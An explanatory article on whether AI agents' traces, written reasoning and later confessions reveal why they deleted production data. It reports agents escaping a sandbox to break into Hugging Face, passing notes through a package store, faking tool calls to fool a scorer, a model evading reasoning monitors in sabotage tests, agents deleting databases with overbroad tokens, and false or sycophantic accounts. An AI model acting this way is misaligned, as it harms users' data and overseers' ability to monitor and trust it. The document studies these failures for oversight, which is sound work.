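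The survey also found that logs often fail to track work that passes between agents or between an agent and a separate system. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Greptime describes how the agent and the server can each produce a trace with no link between them. OpenTelemetry added conventions for linking these traces in version 1.39, but they work only if both sides pass the trace identifier along. If the shop's storage tool ran on an outside company's server, the team would depend on that company to pass the identifier along.

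### Who can read the written reasoning

The sample trace has a place for "any reasoning the provider returned", which will be empty with many current models. According to Anthropic's guide, developers never receive Claude's raw reasoning. At most, they receive a summary written by a different model. Many recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, omit the summary by default. The response then contains a block with no readable text, only a "signature" that holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. The harness returns the signature with later messages so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning, but the customer can't read it. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas and help prevent misuse.

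The missing reasoning can surprise people who thought they had a complete log. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session files that Claude Code had saved on his computer and finding a signature of about 600 characters where he expected reasoning. He advises readers to learn about this before they promise anyone an audit trail. An OpenTelemetry trace can include the number of tokens a model used for reasoning, so the shop's reviewer might know that the model wrote 900 reasoning tokens before it deleted the volume, but be unable to read any of them.

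OpenTelemetry's message format has a part labelled "reasoning" for any thinking text the model returns, so a summary of the model's reasoning can end up under the same label as the original. Some newer Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for a person watching. With summaries on, these updates come back in the same form as summarised reasoning, and Anthropic's guide says the two can't be told apart. A reviewer could easily mistake a progress update for the reasoning that preceded an action.

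A team that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers can read all the text the model produces, including its reasoning. With gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, a developer using the software library kani at a low level adds a component that separates the reasoning from the answer. What a team can read therefore depends on the model and how the team runs it, and a team should check this before changing provider.

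To keep these cases apart, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define four tiers of access, from nearest to the model's computation to furthest away:

- Tier I is the internal computation: the numbers inside the model and the causal paths through them.
- Tier II is the raw reasoning, exactly as the model wrote it.
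- Tier III is a processed version, such as a provider's summary.
- Tier IV is an explanation written for users, in an interface or a report.

An operations team that uses Claude through Anthropic's service has Tier III if it turns summaries on. If it keeps the default on a recent model, it has only the explanations the agent writes for users, which are Tier IV. A team that buys a finished operations agent and sees only its reports also has only Tier IV. A team that runs an open-weight model has Tier II and could in principle examine Tier I, though few on-call engineers are likely to have the research skills to do so.

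Li and colleagues warn that each step away from Tier I can remove or distort information. A summary might drop the model's doubts and changes of mind, or make its reasoning seem more coherent than it was. In the shop's case, the raw text might have read "`orders-db` could be production, but the runbook says old volumes can go", while the summary read "Identified `orders-db` as an old volume". A reviewer with the raw text would learn that the agent had raised the right doubt and dismissed it, which needs a different fix than if it had never raised the doubt. Li and colleagues ran their experiments only on Tiers I and II and left the later steps for future research, so we can't tell from this work how often summaries lose something this important.

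### Whether captured reasoning answers "why"

Some engineers think better tracing largely solves the problem. Jain and Agrawal (2026), who work on Amazon's monitoring service CloudWatch, made this case in a conference talk, *Why Are Your AI's Decisions Hard to Explain?* They accept that ordinary traces show that an agent called a tool but not why. They propose creating one span for each decision and attaching the agent's full reasoning, the information available at the time and the options it rejected. If a step is a retry, a link connects it to the decision that failed. They aim to explain any decision in under 60 seconds.

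An agent often leaves a transcript of the thoughts that led to its action, unlike an engineer who types the wrong command. The agent produces this text before it acts, and the text may help cause the action, so it is more closely connected to the action than an explanation someone asks for a week later.

Jain and Agrawal support their case with three examples. One agent told a customer that a refund had gone through when it hadn't, and engineers used the trace to find, in three minutes, an earlier step where the agent had read the wrong customer's record. Another agent used 50,000 tokens in 90 seconds, and its trace showed the same decision 12 times. In a system of three models that processed documents, accuracy fell from 95% to 65%. The first model had classified an invoice as a contract, so the second made a bad plan, which the third followed correctly, producing bad output. The engineers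 found the underlying fault, an out-of-date prompt, in 15 minutes.

These are a vendor's own accounts, without a comparison group, but the traces plausibly helped by showing where bad information entered and how it spread. As Jain and Agrawal describe them, none of the three diagnoses depended on the model's stated reasons. The record of inputs, outputs and repeated steps was enough, and a team that needs to repair a faulty prompt or stop a loop may need no other explanation.

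The shop's incident is harder because no single input was plainly wrong. Suppose the team had recorded everything and had Tier II access, and the reasoning in the fourth model call read: "`orders-db` is the older volume, and the runbook allows the removal of old volumes." The trace would then rule out three explanations. The request did not name the wrong volume, because the engineer asked for space on staging. The harness did not substitute one name for another, because the model itself wrote `orders-db` in the command. The agent did not overlook an environment label in the list of volumes, because the list contained none.

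The reasoning also suggests that the agent chose the volume by its age. If the agent had written that it rejected `orders-db-stg` as too new, the reasoning would even address why it deleted one volume rather than the other. But the model might have picked `orders-db` because it came first in the list, and then written a sentence about age that fitted the choice. The trace would be identical in both cases. Jain and Agrawal's method would show the reviewer that sentence within a minute, but someone would still have to find out whether age affected the agent's choice.

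## Whether written reasoning shows what drove the action

The shop's reviewer now has a sentence from the agent's reasoning that gives the volume's age as the reason for deleting it. Researchers have spent several years testing, mostly with quiz questions and short puzzles, whether sentences like this report what drove a model's choice. A serious incident with OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 gave investigators much more reasoning to work from.

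### Faithfulness and monitorability

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues, who defined the four tiers of access, apply a strict version of this standard to each step of written reasoning. The numbers inside the model must represent the step's content, and that representation must help cause the output. The agent's sentence about age would pass if the model internally represented `orders-db` as the older volume and that representation made the deletion more likely.

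A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor, which can be a person or another model, can detect it from the available text and actions better than a simple baseline would. Monitorability depends on the monitor, so Li and colleagues want every claim about it to name the kind of monitor. They also want the test to use fresh cases. The baseline matters because when bad behaviour is rare, a monitor can be highly accurate without detecting any of it. If an agent misbehaves in 5 runs out of 100, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time.

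Faithful reasoning can still contain an undetected mistake. If the agent that misread a creation date had written "Last used in 2023, so safe to remove", it would have accurately reported what drove the deletion, but a monitor that couldn't look up the dates couldn't have distinguished this run from a correct one.

Suppose a simple rule flags every delete command aimed at an unlabelled volume. It would catch the deletion of `orders-db` even if the agent's stated reason was made up. That would be enough for an engineer who only wants to stop bad deletions, but a reviewer deciding what to repair would need to know the actual reason.

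### The hint experiment

Researchers usually don't know what drove a model's answer, so they plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor prefers C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the option the cue favours.
4. Count how often the reasoning behind those switched answers mentions the cue.

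Only the cue changed, so it was probably a deciding factor in the switches, even where it doesn't appear in the reasoning. If 30 answers switch and the cue appears in the reasoning for 12 of them, the disclosure rate is 40%, and the other 18 explanations left out something that mattered. The shop could try this itself with a set of test runs, half of which include a note calling `orders-db` obsolete.

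Some answers would have switched by chance, so a careful experimenter repeats the questions or drops those where random variation obscures the effect. A model can also mention a cue without describing how the cue affected it, so the experiment is better at exposing omissions than at confirming that an explanation is faithful.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues used cues such as arranging the example questions so that the right answer was always A. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed for answers that the cue favoured, only one mentioned the cue. Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to, whereas Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in the prompt 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

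Li and colleagues (2026) found that another DeepSeek model mentioned the hint in 73% of a small set of cases. That doesn't establish a trend, because the hints, models and methods of choosing cases all differed between studies. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) cites another 2026 study in which a model's family and training method predicted disclosure better than its size did. A team therefore can't assume that a bigger model will disclose hints more often.

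### A monitor that failed and a monitor that succeeded

Li and colleagues ran two studies to show that evidence for faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. In the first, the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal numbers whether its reasoning contained a step such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes did well, but so did classifiers that saw only the text. Since the model was rereading its own reasoning at the time, the probes may have detected what it was reading rather than what had produced its answer.

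The probe for identifying a vulnerability corresponds to a direction in the model's internal numbers. The researchers then ablated this direction while the model worked, replacing its varying value with a fixed average. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions (p = 0.051, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). The ablation also removed the identification of a vulnerability from the reasoning in 13 of the 27 cases where it had appeared (p = 0.034, which passes the threshold). This is modest evidence that the reasoning and the verdict shared a cause inside the model.

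Next, three OpenAI models served as a jury. Each received the code, DeepSeek's reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer, and rated the analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. On 59 fresh cases, the jury matched the human rating 42% of the time, while rating every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. The jury also scored below this kind of baseline on two other models' analyses. Across DeepSeek and those two models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one that it missed, DeepSeek wrote that hidden null characters could make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same character.

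A human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human ratings. The jury apparently had the information it needed but used it badly, so its failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. The study doesn't prove that any of the reasoning was faithful either, because the ablation tested only part of the connection between reasoning and verdict. Judging a security analysis is also harder than noticing that an agent deleted the wrong volume. Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to make better monitors.

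The second study was a hint experiment with 398 questions. Each question had a plain version and three altered versions, in which an expert endorsed a wrong option, the user favoured that option, or a wrong option was moved to the top of the list. The expert's endorsement had the largest effect. DeepSeek-14B chose the endorsed wrong option 112 times, but some of those answers could have been wrong anyway. In 48 cases, it had answered the plain version correctly. For example, when asked what a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem illustrated, the model correctly chose pilgrimage, but it switched to trade routes when the prompt said that a Stanford professor preferred that answer.

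A GPT-5.4 monitor then sorted 22 cases, half of them switched, without a mistake. But it had access to the correct answers, and every switched case ended in the hinted answer while every other case ended in the correct one. A rule that looked only at the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the reasoning was useful. Seven attempts to find a specific place inside the model where the endorsement took effect all failed. The effect may be spread across the model, or the methods may have been too weak to find it. Either way, the researchers couldn't tell whether reasoning that mentioned the professor described the professor's influence correctly.

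### Labelling each link

Li and colleagues propose attaching a short statement to every claim about written reasoning. The statement would list the property claimed, the text examined and each link the claim depends on, labelled supported, unsupported or assumed. The conclusion is "licensed" if the evidence supports every link, and not licensed if any link is unsupported. If some links are assumed and none is unsupported, the conclusion is "conditionally licensed", and the statement should include a way to test the assumptions.

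| Link | Label in the study of expert endorsements | A test the shop could run |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to its reasoning | Unsupported: the reasoning often mentioned the expert, but no test tied the mention to the computation | Swap the volumes' ages and see whether the choice and the stated reason both change |
| From the reasoning to the output | Assumed: nobody edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changed | Remove the sentence about age and let the agent continue |
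| From the reasoning and output to the monitor's verdict | Supported: 22 of 22 correct | Mix right and wrong deletions and count how many wrong ones the monitor catches |

Li and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a university that audits a tutoring assistant. Their study suggests that the university could use the monitor to flag similar answers that an expert's endorsement had swayed, but that it could not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

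For the shop, the scheme would stop the reviewer from writing "the agent deleted the volume because of its age" when the evidence supports only "the agent wrote that age was its reason". But it also gives teams a reason to avoid testing. A team whose test is inconclusive must call the link unsupported and drop the conclusion, while a team that runs no test can call the link assumed and keep a conditional conclusion. Teams using these labels should therefore distinguish a test that found no connection from one too weak to detect it.

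### Whether the written steps do any work

The hint experiment tests whether the written reasoning leaves something out. Xin tested whether the answer depends on that reasoning, using a puzzle in which the correct state is known at every step. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model follows a list of up to 24 swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a false but possible one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the false arrangement, the model had relied on the text.

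Models that were good at the puzzle scored no better than chance on four or more swaps when they had to answer without writing the steps. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models followed the false step 16–18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97–100% of the time. Some of this increase is automatic, since a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an error forward. But when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit, reliance still rose with size, at least among the models good at the puzzle. Earlier work, by contrast, found that larger models often depended less on their reasoning in ordinary tasks.

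Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found that answers depended much less on the written reasoning when the problems were more varied. They tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of questions in mathematics, logic, planning and science. After each written step, they used the model's internal numbers to estimate whether it had settled on the correct answer, then checked whether the text had reached that answer. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal estimate had stopped changing while the written deliberation continued. Replacing the text of such steps barely affected accuracy, which means that much of this deliberation contributed little to the answer.

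The results probably differ in large part because the tasks do. A long series of swaps has to be followed step by step, while a model may recognise the answer to a science question early on. But Li, Yang and colleagues also found that the text and the internal estimate tended to agree less where written reasoning improved accuracy more. Perhaps only the early steps improved accuracy. The estimate followed only the correct answer, though, so the later text may also have had effects it missed.

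Choosing between `orders-db` and `orders-db-stg` is more like recognising an answer than tracking 24 swaps. Long, careful-sounding reasoning would therefore be weak evidence that the agent weighed everything mentioned in that reasoning.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues argue that readers can mistake coherent reasoning for a view of how the model works. According to Li and colleagues, their survey found that about a quarter of recent papers on chains of thought treated the written reasoning as evidence that a model was interpretable. The share was higher in medicine and autonomous systems, where mistakes can do more harm. The hint experiments support the objection by showing that a fluent explanation can lead to the stated answer yet omit the hint that changed the answer.

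Emmons and colleagues responded to this kind of worry in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) by distinguishing reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model can use a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion, without writing anything down, so a hint tests the first kind. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can read them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that reasoning can therefore be highly informative even if it fails a hint test.

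OpenAI offers another argument, based on how models learn to reason. Training rewards correct results, so it in effect searches for whatever reasoning helps produce them. It doesn't penalize the reasoning itself, so the model has little incentive to disguise it. But reasoning can help a model succeed even if it is incomplete or hard for a person to read.

These papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues argue that visible reasoning isn't enough to establish faithfulness, while Emmons and colleagues claim that monitors can catch behaviour that needs a lot of written reasoning. They would disagree about a particular case if they disagreed about whether the model needed to write out any reasoning to act as it did, and models need to write less as they improve.

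### What OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports a substantial decline. In the card's tests, Astra did a task and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, answered questions about what Astra had done. Sol saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both.

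In the first group of tests, nobody told Astra to hide anything, but its reasoning still helped the monitor less than Sol's did at most reasoning lengths. With access to everything, the monitor also did worse on Astra than on Sol. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When Astra wrote more, most of the gap closed.

In two tests, one on health questions and the other on destructive actions, the gap remained even when the reasoning was longer. The second is more worrying for operations teams. The testers planted a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the change. Turpin and colleagues found the same failure in 2023, and it now appears in one of the strongest models available. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly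 called it a way round the rule. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In the health test, this reflected a real improvement in Astra, because its final answers more often acknowledged the planted change. In another test, Astra scored well only because it hid stolen figures more clumsily.

OpenAI also measured how well models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. One instruction was to think about anything except the history question being asked. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Evidently, when Astra can answer a question from memory, its visible reasoning can be unrelated to the answer.

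Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the length of tasks models can do this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because Astra may not need to write out its steps on a task where an older model did. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text.

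When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. In a sabotage test in a copy of OpenAI's own systems, it often escaped monitors that read only its reasoning, but almost never escaped a sensitive monitor that was built for the test and saw the whole run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. That is fair, but the decline in ordinary conditions matters more to a team whose agent has made an honest mistake.

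Developers can make the problem worse by grading a model's reasoning during training. OpenAI warned in 2025 that models under strong pressure to write acceptable reasoning can learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant grading of this kind on Astra, and it is still investigating why Astra has so much control over its reasoning.

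### What reasoning records explained in the Hugging Face incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argued that chains of thought can help identify the causes of incidents, and gave the example of an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed a plan to cheat in a test by skipping the checks on its code. In a far bigger case in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the company's review of reasoning and actions from past training and tests.

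The reasoning made otherwise puzzling events understandable. In May, an agent that needed a missing protein database wrote a small file into OpenAI's internal store of software packages. A log would show an odd file in the wrong place. The agent's reasoning showed that it thought another agent might have the database and realised it could leave that agent a note. Other agents later found such notes, and agents came to use the store as a message board.

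METR and Redwood Research also examined the incident, with access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents trying to fake their own records. At least 96 transcripts contained false tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Where METR found reasoning about faking records, the aim was always to fool the automatic scorer. The agents thought it would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Someone who saw only the actions might conclude that the agents were hiding from their human supervisors.

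Some of the recorded actions here were false, and the agent's reasoning helped to show why, although people usually trust an agent's recorded actions more than its words. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, whereas METR found altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The two may be describing different records. METR's examples were small and obvious tests, and it can't rule out better-hidden examples.

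The investigators had raw reasoning from more than a thousand runs, but they still had to interpret it, and they disagreed about the motive for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, partly because many believed their tasks were impossible. The agents may have had both motives, in different proportions at different times.

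Evidence beyond what the agents wrote about themselves supports part of the explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that impossible tasks were a deciding factor. OpenAI also found that agents attacked infrastructure far less often in later tests that used its production harness and instructions, so the missing safeguards mattered too.

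METR's method has a weakness. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining. METR also couldn't test its conclusions by running the main model again, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure in July. OpenAI says one of these attacks aimed to make the target run software that the agent controlled, so that the agent could complete its task. But OpenAI doesn't say that this explanation came from reasoning records, and METR's investigation did not cover these attacks. The evidence that reasoning records helped investigators comes from the Hugging Face attack, the earlier misuse of the package store and OpenAI's review of training.

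Reading the agents' reasoning might also have given a warning in time to act. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads both reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight about a known case, but it fits with how openly the agents wrote about cheating.

### Long operational tasks

Long operational tasks partly support the argument made by Emmons and colleagues. An agent that investigates an outage for hours has to connect many readings, form a theory and revise it, which it probably can't do without writing. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked for days and wrote a great deal about their plans. A monitor that reads such text has a good chance of noticing that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

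A long run also contains hundreds of small choices, any of which can cause the damage. The agent can pick a volume in a single step, using a tool result from an hour earlier without writing down that it did so. Its reasoning may therefore give a good explanation of why it was clearing disk space but a poor one of why it chose `orders-db`.

None of the experiments above measured faithfulness on live operations. Xin used box puzzles, and both teams led by Li used short tasks with known answers. OpenAI's sabotage test came closer because it used working copies of storage and access systems, but its testers told the model to misbehave and hide it. We don't know how often an agent gives a false reason for an honest mistake during a long maintenance job.

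One of AISI's tests, reported in OpenAI's system card, shows how hard it is to tell from an agent's written reasoning what drove its actions. Astra worked on simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have internet access by accident. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, so the wording was clearly a deciding factor. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning always covered what the exercise allowed, yet Astra still often went beyond those limits. The reasoning also frequently included the possibility that the whole environment was fake. AISI can't yet say how much this influenced Astra's actions and is running further experiments to find out.

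## What an agent's own account is worth after the event

The shop's reviewer can also ask the agent why it deleted `orders-db`. The agent will almost certainly give a clear answer, perhaps with an apology. Unlike written reasoning, this after-the-fact account can't have helped cause the deletion.

### How the agent produces its answer

The harness adds the reviewer's question to the end of the context, and the model generates a reply the same way it generated the delete command. It works from that context and what it learned in training, because there is no stored record of its decision to look up.

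If the earlier reasoning is still in the context, the agent can repeat it. "I chose the older volume" would then accurately report what the agent wrote, but it would add little to the reviewer's evidence because it comes from that same reasoning. If the order of the list had in fact determined the choice, the later answer would repeat the original error. When the provider returns the reasoning only in encrypted form, as with some recent Claude models, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent is reporting it or inventing it.

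The agent's answer could also draw on information about the earlier choice that was never written down, because the same model given exactly the same text computes nearly the same internal numbers again. A model computes these numbers for every piece of text in its context.

Much of this is lost when the context changes. If the harness has shortened the conversation, or the provider has dropped the reasoning, the agent may see only a command and its result. It then has to infer a motive, as an outside engineer would. A new session that reads a pasted log is in the same position, and a different model can't recover the first model's internal numbers even from a complete transcript. People may not notice that the model has changed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how an automatic safety measure moved the developer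 to Claude Opus 4.8 before the deletion. If the developer had gone back to the original model and asked it to explain the deletion, it would have been explaining another model's action.

The agent also knows more when it answers than when it acted, because someone has told it that `orders-db` was production. It may write that it "failed to check for production data". That describes the mistake correctly, but the agent may never have considered such a check at the time.

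### How the question shapes the answer

Suppose the reviewer asks, "Why did you ignore the warning about production?" The shop's agent saw no such warning, but it might still apologise for ignoring one. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this effect in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user doubted an answer and asked whether the model was sure, an early Claude model wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Newer models may be better at standing by correct answers, but an accusing question still encourages them to admit fault.

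It is safer to ask the agent what it checked before it ran the command and where each check appears in the log. The reviewer can also ask for the reason in different words in separate copies of the saved conversation. If the reason changes with the wording, it probably came from the wording. Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence, because the same model produces every answer and will tend to give the same plausible reasons.

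### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a browser-based coding platform. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. Tom's Hardware reports that "when pushed", the agent said it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. According to Analytics India Magazine, it said it had panicked on seeing an empty database and had assumed its command would be safe. Lemkin also asked it to rank the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm involving AI.

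A log could show whether the agent had received an empty result before it ran the command, but not whether it had panicked. People often say they panicked when they explain a rash act, so a model trained on their writing could easily give the same explanation whether or not anything like panic had affected its choice.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. Analytics India Magazine had reported as fact that the deletion could not be reversed. An on-call engineer who believed the same thing might have given up on data that was still there.

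Restoring the data can also damage the evidence. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback covers "any database changes and AI conversation context". Anyone who wants to question the agent should therefore save the conversation before rolling back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Fortune lists the changes he announced, including automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes would have protected Lemkin's data whether or not the agent had panicked.

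### What the PocketOS confession left out

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production data from Railway, a cloud host. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume.

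Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this "the agent on the record, in writing", but Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks why anyone would trust a chatbot that had just helped cause a disaster to assign blame for it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also warns that some of the public details come from the chatbot.

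Parts of the confession have outside support. Crane says the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. But the specific rule the agent cited forbids destructive commands in Git, which tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent extended that rule to a database volume when explaining itself. This is a sensible reading, but it doesn't show that the agent thought of the rule before the deletion and disregarded it.

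The confession also never mentions the token, without which the deletion would have failed. The two companies agree that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that it could do far more than the task required, but they disagree about why. Crane says PocketOS created it to add and remove web domains, and that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says this token covered the whole account and that narrower ones were available, including some limited to a single project or environment. He concedes that Railway's token-creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". None of the ordinary tokens he lists is limited to one kind of operation, so Crane may be right that PocketOS couldn't have created one that only managed domains.

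The command that Crane published went to Railway's general API, which scripts also use and which Abdelwahab calls a legacy endpoint. It therefore did not go through Railway's separate connection for agents, although according to The Verge's summary, the token gave access through Railway's "API for AI agents".

Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when he believed that the recent backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway also changed the interface so that people can undo a deletion for 48 hours. Readers of the confession would have learned that the agent should have been more careful, but not that the deletion had no undo period or how broad the token's permissions were.

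### The production database passed off as disposable

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reset a live database on 28 July 2026 while repairing a developer's personal project. The agent first wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It soon reported that it had destroyed the database and was at fault, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). The loss it reported was real, as the reset had affected all 22 tables.

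The command shows how that happened. The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma can use a second, disposable "shadow" database for this, but the agent gave it the production database's address instead. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma therefore wiped the production database, then rebuilt its tables from an outdated set of instructions. Antipov reports that two tables disappeared because those instructions didn't include them.

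It is less clear why the agent supplied that address. Antipov says it mistook production for a temporary environment, but it may have known the address was for production without knowing that Prisma would wipe whatever database it was given. Either mistake would lead to the same command, and "the fault is mine" fits both. A clear label on the production database might prevent the first mistake but wouldn't help with the second.

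Madden, who leads Prisma's engineering team, calls such accidents "tool failures" and says the next version of Prisma will not need a shadow database. He is promoting that version, but the change would remove this danger even if nobody found out which mistake the agent had made.

### An apology and 614 folder links

An agent's apology can be honest and still explain little, as happened after Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in September 2026. A developer had asked it to refresh a mirror, or copy, of a project on Windows. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the agent found the existing script couldn't do this, so it wrote a replacement that first deleted the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them and deleted what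 it found in the live project.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 to the old copy and the other 48,218 to the live project. The script also damaged the local Git history, and there was no current copy elsewhere. After the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, and said it had broken something. Fadilpašić (2026) puts the apology in the headline, *'I broke something'*.

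That message was useful as a warning to the developer to stop working and look at the damage, but it didn't mention junctions. The developer identified their role by analysing the script. This finding suggests a specific repair, which is to make the script recognise junctions and leave them alone.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* goes further and says that the AI failed to recognise the junctions. The developer's analysis supports only the claim that the script failed to recognise them. The model might not have detected any junctions in the copy, or it might have detected them and written faulty code to handle them. No independent source has confirmed the size of the loss, and the developer has since deleted the original post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

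### Experiments on whether models can report their own processing

In these incidents, nobody could compare the agent's account with what had happened inside the model. Researchers can do this in simpler cases. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the total while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It had not used this method but had learned to describe it, probably from the many explanations people have written. The researchers saw only an approximation of the model's workings, but the two methods are different enough for the mismatch to be clear.

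A correct description of a process could still come from general knowledge. To rule this out, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey planted the thing to be reported, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also from 2025:

1. Record the pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as text written in capitals.
2. Add that pattern to the model's numbers during an unrelated conversation.
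3. Ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

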